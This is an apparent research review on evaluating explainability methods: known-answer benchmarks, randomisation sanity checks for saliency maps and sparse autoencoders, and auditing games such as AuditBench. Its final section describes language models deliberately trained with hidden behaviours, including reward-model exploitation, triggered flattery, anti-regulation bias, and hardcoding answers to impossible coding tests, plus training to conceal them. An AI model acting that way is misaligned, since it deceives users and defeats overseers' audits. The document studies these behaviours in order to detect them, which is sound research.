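A table has no parts to remove, so here the researchers lower one feature by a single step and record the change.

They tested nine explainers, including two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to sequences. RISE hides random parts of the input, and LORE derives logical rules. For the similarity score below, the true and estimated importances are each scaled to sum to 1. The score is the sum of the smaller value for each feature, so a perfect match scores 1.

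| Explainer | Silhouettes | Sequences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, no explainer came close to the right answer, and the gaps between explainers were small compared with the variation from image to image. LIME was furthest from the right answer but came first, with 0.93, on a measure of whether an explainer ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.51 on that measure, where chance is 0.5. LIME divides the picture into regions first, which helps it avoid assigning importance to the background. The ranking of explainers therefore depends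 on how researchers measure closeness to the right answer, even when that answer is known.

### What counts as a contribution

Gradient gets a near-perfect score on the table because lowering a feature by one small step measures how sensitive the output is at that point, as a gradient does. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP were instead set up to measure the effect of moving each feature all the way from zero to its present value.

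For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at the input (0.1, 0.5, 1), small steps give importances in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, while the contributions relative to zero are 0.3, 1 and 1. An explainer that reported these contributions exactly would have a similarity score of only 0.63, even though it would be correct by its own definition. The scores of 0.60 to 0.64 in the last column may therefore be a poor measure of those explainers' accuracy.

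Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, had objected to an earlier benchmark by Guidotti on similar grounds. A feature's gradient can be negative while its overall contribution is positive. For example, an applicant's savings might raise a credit score overall even if slightly more savings would lower it.

Definitions also diverge when features interact. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 if an applicant has both a job and a deposit, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, compared with one who has neither, four reasonable definitions give four answers:

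| Definition of contribution | Job | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when only this feature is removed | 1 | 1 |
| Gain when only this feature is added to the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Loss when the job is removed first, then the deposit | 1 | 0 |

Removing either feature loses the approval, so each gets full credit under the first definition, and the credits add up to twice the output. Neither feature alone produces an approval, so both get zero in the second row. The Shapley value is ½ for each because the feature added second gets all the credit, and each feature is second in half of the orderings. In the last row, removing the deposit changes nothing because the approval is already lost.

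The benchmark *XAI-Units* uses more than one of these definitions. It splits the credit equally for AND, but for its network with interacting features it removes one feature of each pair and then the other, as in the last row. Exact Shapley values don't match the credit assigned this second way. At least part of the 0.073 error that Lee and colleagues report on that network for a Shapley-based explainer therefore comes from the difference in definition.

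The September 2026 framework removes one part at a time, as in the first row, so it underrates parts that can substitute for each other. If either the beak or the wings would be enough to identify a bird, removing just one doesn't change the prediction. Both then get an importance of zero, even though removing both would change it.

When features are correlated, researchers must also choose which version of the Shapley value to use. The loan model uses postcode but not housing type, which is closely linked to it. One version varies the features independently and gives housing type no credit. Another accounts for the correlation and splits the credit between the two. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. The first is the natural choice for a study of whether explainers describe the model.

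### Reading the answer from an additive model

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid part of this dispute by using models that add up separate terms, such as F = x₁² + x₂x₃. The value of each term is its true contribution. For the input (2, 3, 4), the terms are 4 and 12. No explainer in their study gives credit to a pair of features, so their matching algorithm, MatchEffects, adds the credits for x₂ and x₃ and compares the total with 12. Credits of 5 and 7 would match, but so would credits of 1 and 11. Because the method compares only totals, it doesn't need a rule for dividing credit within an interacting group, but it also can't detect a bad division.

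They also trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending and home-equity loans. They scored the explainers by cosine distance, which is 0 when the estimated contributions are in the right proportions and 1 when they are unrelated to the true ones. SHAP's average distance was at most 0.003 for every model, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

This is strong evidence that the SHAP software calculates what it is meant to, but weaker evidence that SHAP's definition is the best one, because the test nearly guarantees SHAP's success. For a model made of separate terms, the Shapley credits for each group of features add up to that group's contribution minus its average, and the researchers add the average back before scoring. SHAPR, a variant that allows for correlated features, did worse than SHAP on the house-price data, with distances of 0.11 and 0.21. SHAPR aims more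 at being true to the data, so it may have scored worse simply for that reason.

The researchers also generated 2,000 artificial formulas. SHAP could explain 91% of them and LIME only 39%, so their average scores covered different sets of formulas. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew only because the more complicated formulas, on which it had failed, were left out of its average. Scoring the explainers only on formulas that all of them could handle would remove this confound.

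### A transparent model of heart-attack history

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a similar check on a model with a practical purpose. They used 442,067 responses to a US health survey to train models to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. Researchers can read each term's importance directly from this model.

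The study compared rankings of importance using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of features and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on the order of 90% of pairs.

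The researchers also applied TreeSHAP to a different model, XGBoost, and compared the result with the transparent model's importances. The τ was 0.884, which means the two rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. The two models were equally accurate but may use the features differently, so the remaining disagreement could come from errors by TreeSHAP, a real difference between the models, or both.

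To separate the two, Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the transparent model itself. KernelSHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.626 regardless of the number of samples, and it found only about six of the ten most important features. A difference between models can't account for these gaps. The result doesn't show that TreeSHAP is better than KernelSHAP, because TreeSHAP's 0.884 and KernelSHAP's 0.870 come from explanations of different models.

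The gaps may still not be due entirely to the explainers. The "samples" appear to be survey respondents whose predictions the explainer explained. An average over 25 people would differ from the average over everyone even if each explanation were perfect, so part of KernelSHAP's improvement may come from including more people. Averaging the transparent model's own contributions over the same 25 people would show how much. The number of people can't explain why LIME stopped improving, but LIME also received categories, such as the respondent's state, coded as numbers, which may have made its task harder.

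### Whether simple test models flatter some explainers

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on their hand-built networks and on ordinary networks trained to do the same tasks. Each cell gives the mean squared error for the hand-built network, then for the trained one.

| Explainer | Weighted sum | Interacting features | Features that cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
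| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |

All four explainers are almost perfect on a weighted sum, so that test doesn't distinguish between them. Integrated Gradients is also perfect on the hand-built network with interacting features, but not on the trained one. The trained network may have learned a slightly different rule, or the hand-built one may have been unusually easy for this explainer. On features that cancel out, Integrated Gradients does better on the trained network, because the hand-built one cancels them in a way that makes the gradients it relies on zero. The other three explainers use only inputs and outputs, and their errors on interacting features barely change between the two networks.

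A deeper reason that results from simple models may not carry over to complicated ones is that some explanations are informative only if the reader knows the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, but informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow. Likewise, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the reader knows its slope and curvature are limited.

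Despite these proofs, SHAP may still calculate its values correctly for a deep tree, and a large trained model may behave more simply than its design allows. But benchmarks mostly use small, simple models, where readers can learn the most from explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that errors grew with the number of features and interactions. They note that a test like theirs can identify a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information to each explanation, such as how stable the model's predictions are, so that readers know how far they can rely on it.

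## Comparisons with random models and random explainers

Nobody can write down the right explanation of a large trained model in advance, but researchers can make a version of the model that has learned nothing by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. They can also randomise part of an explainer, or its output. Pairing a trained or randomised model with an intact or randomised explainer gives four combinations.

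| | Real explainer | Randomised explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained model** | The case of interest | The score an explainer can get without having found anything |
| **Randomised model** | The explanation or score that appears when the model has learned nothing | The lowest score the measure is likely to give |

A study that compares the two cells in the top row is an ordinary explainer-focused comparison in which one explainer is random. ROAR's random pixel rankings and the placebo explanations given to fraud analysts were both used as the random explainer.

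Comparing the two cells in the left column reverses the usual design by keeping the explainer fixed and changing the model. It estimates Y(A, f) − Y(A, f_random) instead of Y(A, f) − Y(B, f). The change of model, which would be a confound in a comparison of explainers, is the treatment here. The two models differ only in what training added, so an explainer that describes what a model has learned should give different results for each. The comparison can show whether explainer A responds to the model's training at all, but not whether A's explanations are correct or better than B's.

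### Randomising a classifier layer by layer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from a trained model with heatmaps from randomised versions of it. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights block by block, starting at the output end, until all 17 blocks were random. After each step, they made new heatmaps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others unchanged.

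Plain gradients changed substantially, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Guided Backprop calculates gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the layers. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird can easily take it as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

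For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the similarity measure included the sign of each pixel's credit. With signs included, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When signs were ignored, the heatmaps stayed similar to the original, and the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

The credits assigned to pixels can resemble the input image even when the model's weights are random. Suppose a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ receives three pixels with values (0, 1, 5). With a baseline of zeros, their credits are 0, w₂ and 5w₃. New random weights will often flip the signs, but the first pixel always gets zero and the third usually gets the credit that is largest in magnitude.

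In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. On images of handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still assigned positive attributions to most of the digit, although the network had learned no real relationship between digits and labels.

### Why heatmaps can stay similar

Later critics agreed that explanations should depend on a model's weights, but disputed how to interpret the similarity scores. One objection is that if a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so accurate heatmaps of the two would look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape in images that contained both. Gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that mattered to each network,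 and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. Guided Backprop can therefore pass the random-network test on a suitable task, but its failure on ordinary photographs still matters to anyone who wants to use it on them.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomising the top layers leaves part of the model's behaviour in place. A pixel that the lower layers don't use can't affect the output, whatever the layers above do. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer near the output of such a network, the network's class scores remained correlated with the original ones. An accurate explanation should therefore also stay partly the same.

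Large activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations, the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights, according to a theorem in the paper.

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that noise gets the best scores. A common similarity measure, SSIM, includes the factor

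(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two heatmaps with a correlation of 0.5 score about 0.50, while two unrelated patches of noise score about 0.005. Lower similarity counts as better, so an explainer that returned random numbers would beat one that correctly showed what had stayed the same. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

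On three image classifiers, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients in randomisation tests but better when the researchers blurred the regions each method marked as important. Tests that alter images have their own biases, so these results don't settle which methods are more faithful. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights, not to rank methods.

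### Repairs to the randomisation test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the test. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. It also randomises the network from the input end, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the old pattern. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version. The largest gap in similarity between explainers shrank only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another. Either noise explains little of the gap, or averaging removes only part of the noise.

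The second version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each heatmap's values are, using their entropy ξ, and calculates

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) ÷ ξ_trained

Random heatmaps are about equally disordered before and after the network is randomized, so they score close to zero rather than highest. But this version depends on faithful explanations becoming more disordered after randomization, which may not happen for every explainer and architecture.

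Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the test result also depends on how the random weights are generated. It can also depend on the correlation measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original test to its own image classifier and reports more similarity after randomisation with one measure than with another.

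### Sparse autoencoders and automated scoring

Researchers have since applied both kinds of comparison to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are explainers for a model's internal activity. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, this vector has 2,304 entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction, or pattern across the entries, and using only a few features at a time.

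An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction in this vector, and c is a constant. Researchers call the z's latents rather than features because they want to find out whether the z's correspond to the model's real features. For the word "Paris", the active latents might include one for French places and one for capital cities. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few latents active.

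An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use language models to label them. In a typical procedure, one language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "words about measurement". A second model reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing gives 0.50.

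This is a simulatability test with a language model as the reader, but the reader predicts a latent's activity instead of the explained model's output. A description can get a perfect score even if the latent has no effect on that output.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the left-column comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated it.

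On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control used the trained model but replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, so the activity had no consistent relationship to the text. Its scores stayed close to chance. On smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

The latents did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to the token "file" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

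In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, defenders of SAEs blamed the scoring. They pointed out that latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random model can score well with only those. One commenter quoted Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, which included a check on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for the rest.

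Heap and colleagues largely agree with this defence. They say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and they suggest an SAE may describe a random model correctly. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. A random network can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text, much as a skip connection preserves part of a classifier's behaviour.

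Tests with a known answer separate trained and random models more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues with a model trained on chess moves. SAE latents reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. However, there is no comparable list of everything a language model ought to represent.

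### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the top-row comparison. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, but the activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.
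- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The main experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. In the headline results, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

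Probing tests whether the latent most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, is enough to detect the concept in new text. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the others.

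The table gives the results for one SAE design with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

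The headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but scores 0.554 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would never change the target fact and always preserve the others. In the other two layers tested, one of them in a different model, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the baselines' similar scores there mean little.

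Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across all their designs and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per condition, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality. The gaps are often small, however, especially for interpretability and single-latent probing. With so many latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

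The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn to reach about 0.6 with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an exact match with any given feature is practically impossible, but a partial match may be enough to score well. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, so most of the performance remained even though the directions could move much less.

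### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and level of sparsity, and counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 43%. Reconstruction accuracy therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

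The features' uneven frequencies help explain this. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data by learning those features and approximating the rest.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, where frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained version. The artificial features were also independent, unlike features in real text.

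### What similar scores say about the explainer

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether an SAE has found a model's real features, and the SAE gets a high interpretability score. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(score if it has found them) ÷ P(score if it has not)

If an SAE with random directions would score almost as well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the score should barely change the researcher's odds in either direction. These metrics therefore can't show that an SAE works, but that doesn't prove SAEs find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

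Some other tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work by Makelov and colleagues on a task in which GPT-2 small must identify the indirect object of a sentence. They tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of switching to a different sentence, and a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding terms, for example in formal mathematics and across languages. A trained SAE significantly outperformed a random encoder of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons.

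The size of the gap also depends on the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder baseline to two models that summarise satellite observations. With 16 active latents, the baseline explained 78% of the variance for one model and 54% for the other. Trained SAEs explained more than 90% for the second model.

Beating a random explainer is still only weak evidence in a method's favor. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, tested how well simple rules could predict when each feature was active. The median score was 0.699 for SAE latents and 0.220 for random features, but 0.751 for the model's own activation entries with small values removed. However, those entries reconstructed the model's activity much less accurately than the SAE latents did.

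A random explainer shows whether a metric gives high scores too easily. Researchers need an explainer they know to be right to test whether the metric gives good explainers high scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes such a test by Chanin (2026), who built an SAE from the true directions in an artificial dataset and gave it the exact strength of each. On one widely used metric, which measures how well latents can isolate and remove an unwanted correlation, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one.

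## AI investigators given different auditing tools

A partly random explainer can get almost as high an automated score as a trained one, so some researchers instead test whether an explainer helps someone do a task. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour, such as flattering every user, and an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour has to identify it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the purpose of these games as measuring a tool's uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it.

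### From human teams to AI agents

Marks and colleagues introduced the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams of people examined a language model whose hidden goal was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three teams found the goal.

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit. Human auditors also differ in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) proposed using AI agents, which can start every attempt from the same state with no memory of earlier ones. Its agent, which had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

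Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these figures may be too high. The agents also failed in ways people usually don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person, and vice versa.

### The design of AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger game, *AuditBench*. They trained four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to show each of 14 behaviours, for a total of 56 test models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, some of the models give only positive feedback to a user who claims to work at Anthropic.

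The four versions come from two choices. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then gave the model either a weaker or a stronger form of training not to admit the behaviour.

The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the test model, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model, which knew the planted behaviour, counted the run as a success if any guess matched. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for each test model.

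The same investigator used every tool on the same test models, so differences between tools can't be due to the investigator or the models. The repeated runs make the averages fairly precise for these 56 models. They don't show how well the tools would work on other behaviours or with other investigators, just as hundreds of orders couldn't make up for having only three fraud analysts.

### What the investigator receives

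Black-box tools use only the test model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal activity. The table shows what each tool adds to ordinary chat. In the three "assisted" versions, an auxiliary language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator can suggest a topic for them.

| Tool | What the investigator receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ordinary replies | 35.5% |
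| Prefilling, user sampling, text completion | Replies with a chosen opening, messages written as if by the user, or continuations of plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | A batch of replies with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | A batch of messages written as if by users | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | A batch of text continuations | 58.0% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
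| Honesty steering (white-box) | Each reply next to a second one, produced while pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. The logit lens lists the words that a middle layer's activity would predict. These four tools had a mean success rate of about 38 or 39%, calculated by subtraction from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for groups of models.

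### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. A researcher runs the test model on some text and copies one or more activation vectors. The oracle's prompt contains a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each vector. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h changes to

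h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the copied vector and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so vectors from different sources have a similar influence. The oracle then answers in words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, including yes/no questions and predictions of the text before or after a set of activations. In three tests on models that withheld information, the oracles did better than every earlier white-box tool. They scored 59% on one test, against 52% for the best earlier tool, and 21% against 4% on another. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tests.

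An activation oracle's answer can be fluent but uninformative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text alone. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that half of oracles' free-form answers are too generic to check. Making the oracle choose between fixed options helps, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't know which options to list.

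### Which tools helped

The three assisted black-box tools raised success by 16 to 22.5 percentage points over chat alone. Most of this gain came from models trained on documents. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on demonstrations.

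White-box tools helped on one of the four groups of models. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, both figures were about 34%. On models with stronger concealment training, white-box tools did worse than chat, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for demonstration-trained ones. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

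These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. A mistake in the original training data caused some models to add an invented user message after their own replies. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

The correction affects comparisons with later tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 59% for a new tool, 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool, using the same investigator and scoring rule. All three results predate the correction, so the new tool's 59% is not directly comparable with the corrected 58.0% for assisted text completion, which comes from different test models. A fair comparison requires running the new tool on the corrected models.

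### Finding a bias against AI regulation

In one example, the test model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had the sparse autoencoder tool. The tool listed the latents that were active while the model processed 50 general questions. Some had labels related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about AI policy and found that it opposed regulation of AI in particular.

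The latents suggested a topic, and the investigator found the behaviour by asking questions about it. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues selected this case from 672 combinations of tool and test model, so some differences of this size would probably occur by chance. Other tools also did better on the same model. The investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion.

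### Why useful output doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed towards it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the output at once and made ten guesses at the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the investigator's results, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

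The static tests may exaggerate the gap because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that an investigator would have no reason to notice. For sparse autoencoders, the investigator also had more irrelevant material to sort through, since it received output from 50 questions while the static tests used output from one.

Transcripts of the investigations suggest three causes. One is that the investigator often didn't use the tool it was given, and it never called the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Among document-trained models, the investigator found the target behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the assisted version of the tool reliably revealed them.

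Tools also distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the test model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. Petri raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the altered replies often included false confessions.

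In other runs, the investigator had good evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis from it. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder tool listed latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

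*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) proposes measuring such failures separately, as conditional probabilities. Adapted to an auditing game, the chance of succeeding through a tool is

P(success through tool) = P(used) × P(evidence, if used) × P(correct guess, if evidence)

Suppose an investigator uses a tool in a third of runs, gets evidence in 90% of those, and turns the evidence into a correct guess 60% of the time. The chance of success through the tool is 18%. If the investigator always used it, the chance would be 54%, with no change to the tool's output.

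The formula doesn't account for the tool distracting the investigator, which lowers the chance of succeeding by other means. It also can't show whether the evidence caused a correct guess, because the investigator might have made the same guess without it. Measuring the tool's total effect still requires a chat-only arm.

### Tool, packaging and reader

The uplift in an auditing game belongs to a combination of the tool, the way researchers package it, and the reader:

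uplift = Y(tool, packaging, reader; f) − Y(chat only, reader; f)

How a tool was packaged had a large effect in AuditBench. Text completion scored about 35% when the investigator had to write its own prompts and 58% when an auxiliary model wrote them. That gap is larger than the differences between most of the tools.

Assistance also gives the investigator more material, because a single request can return 100 outputs that don't count towards the investigator's 25,000-token limit. No configuration had the auxiliary model write 100 ordinary chat questions, so some of the gain may come from asking more varied questions rather than from the special techniques.

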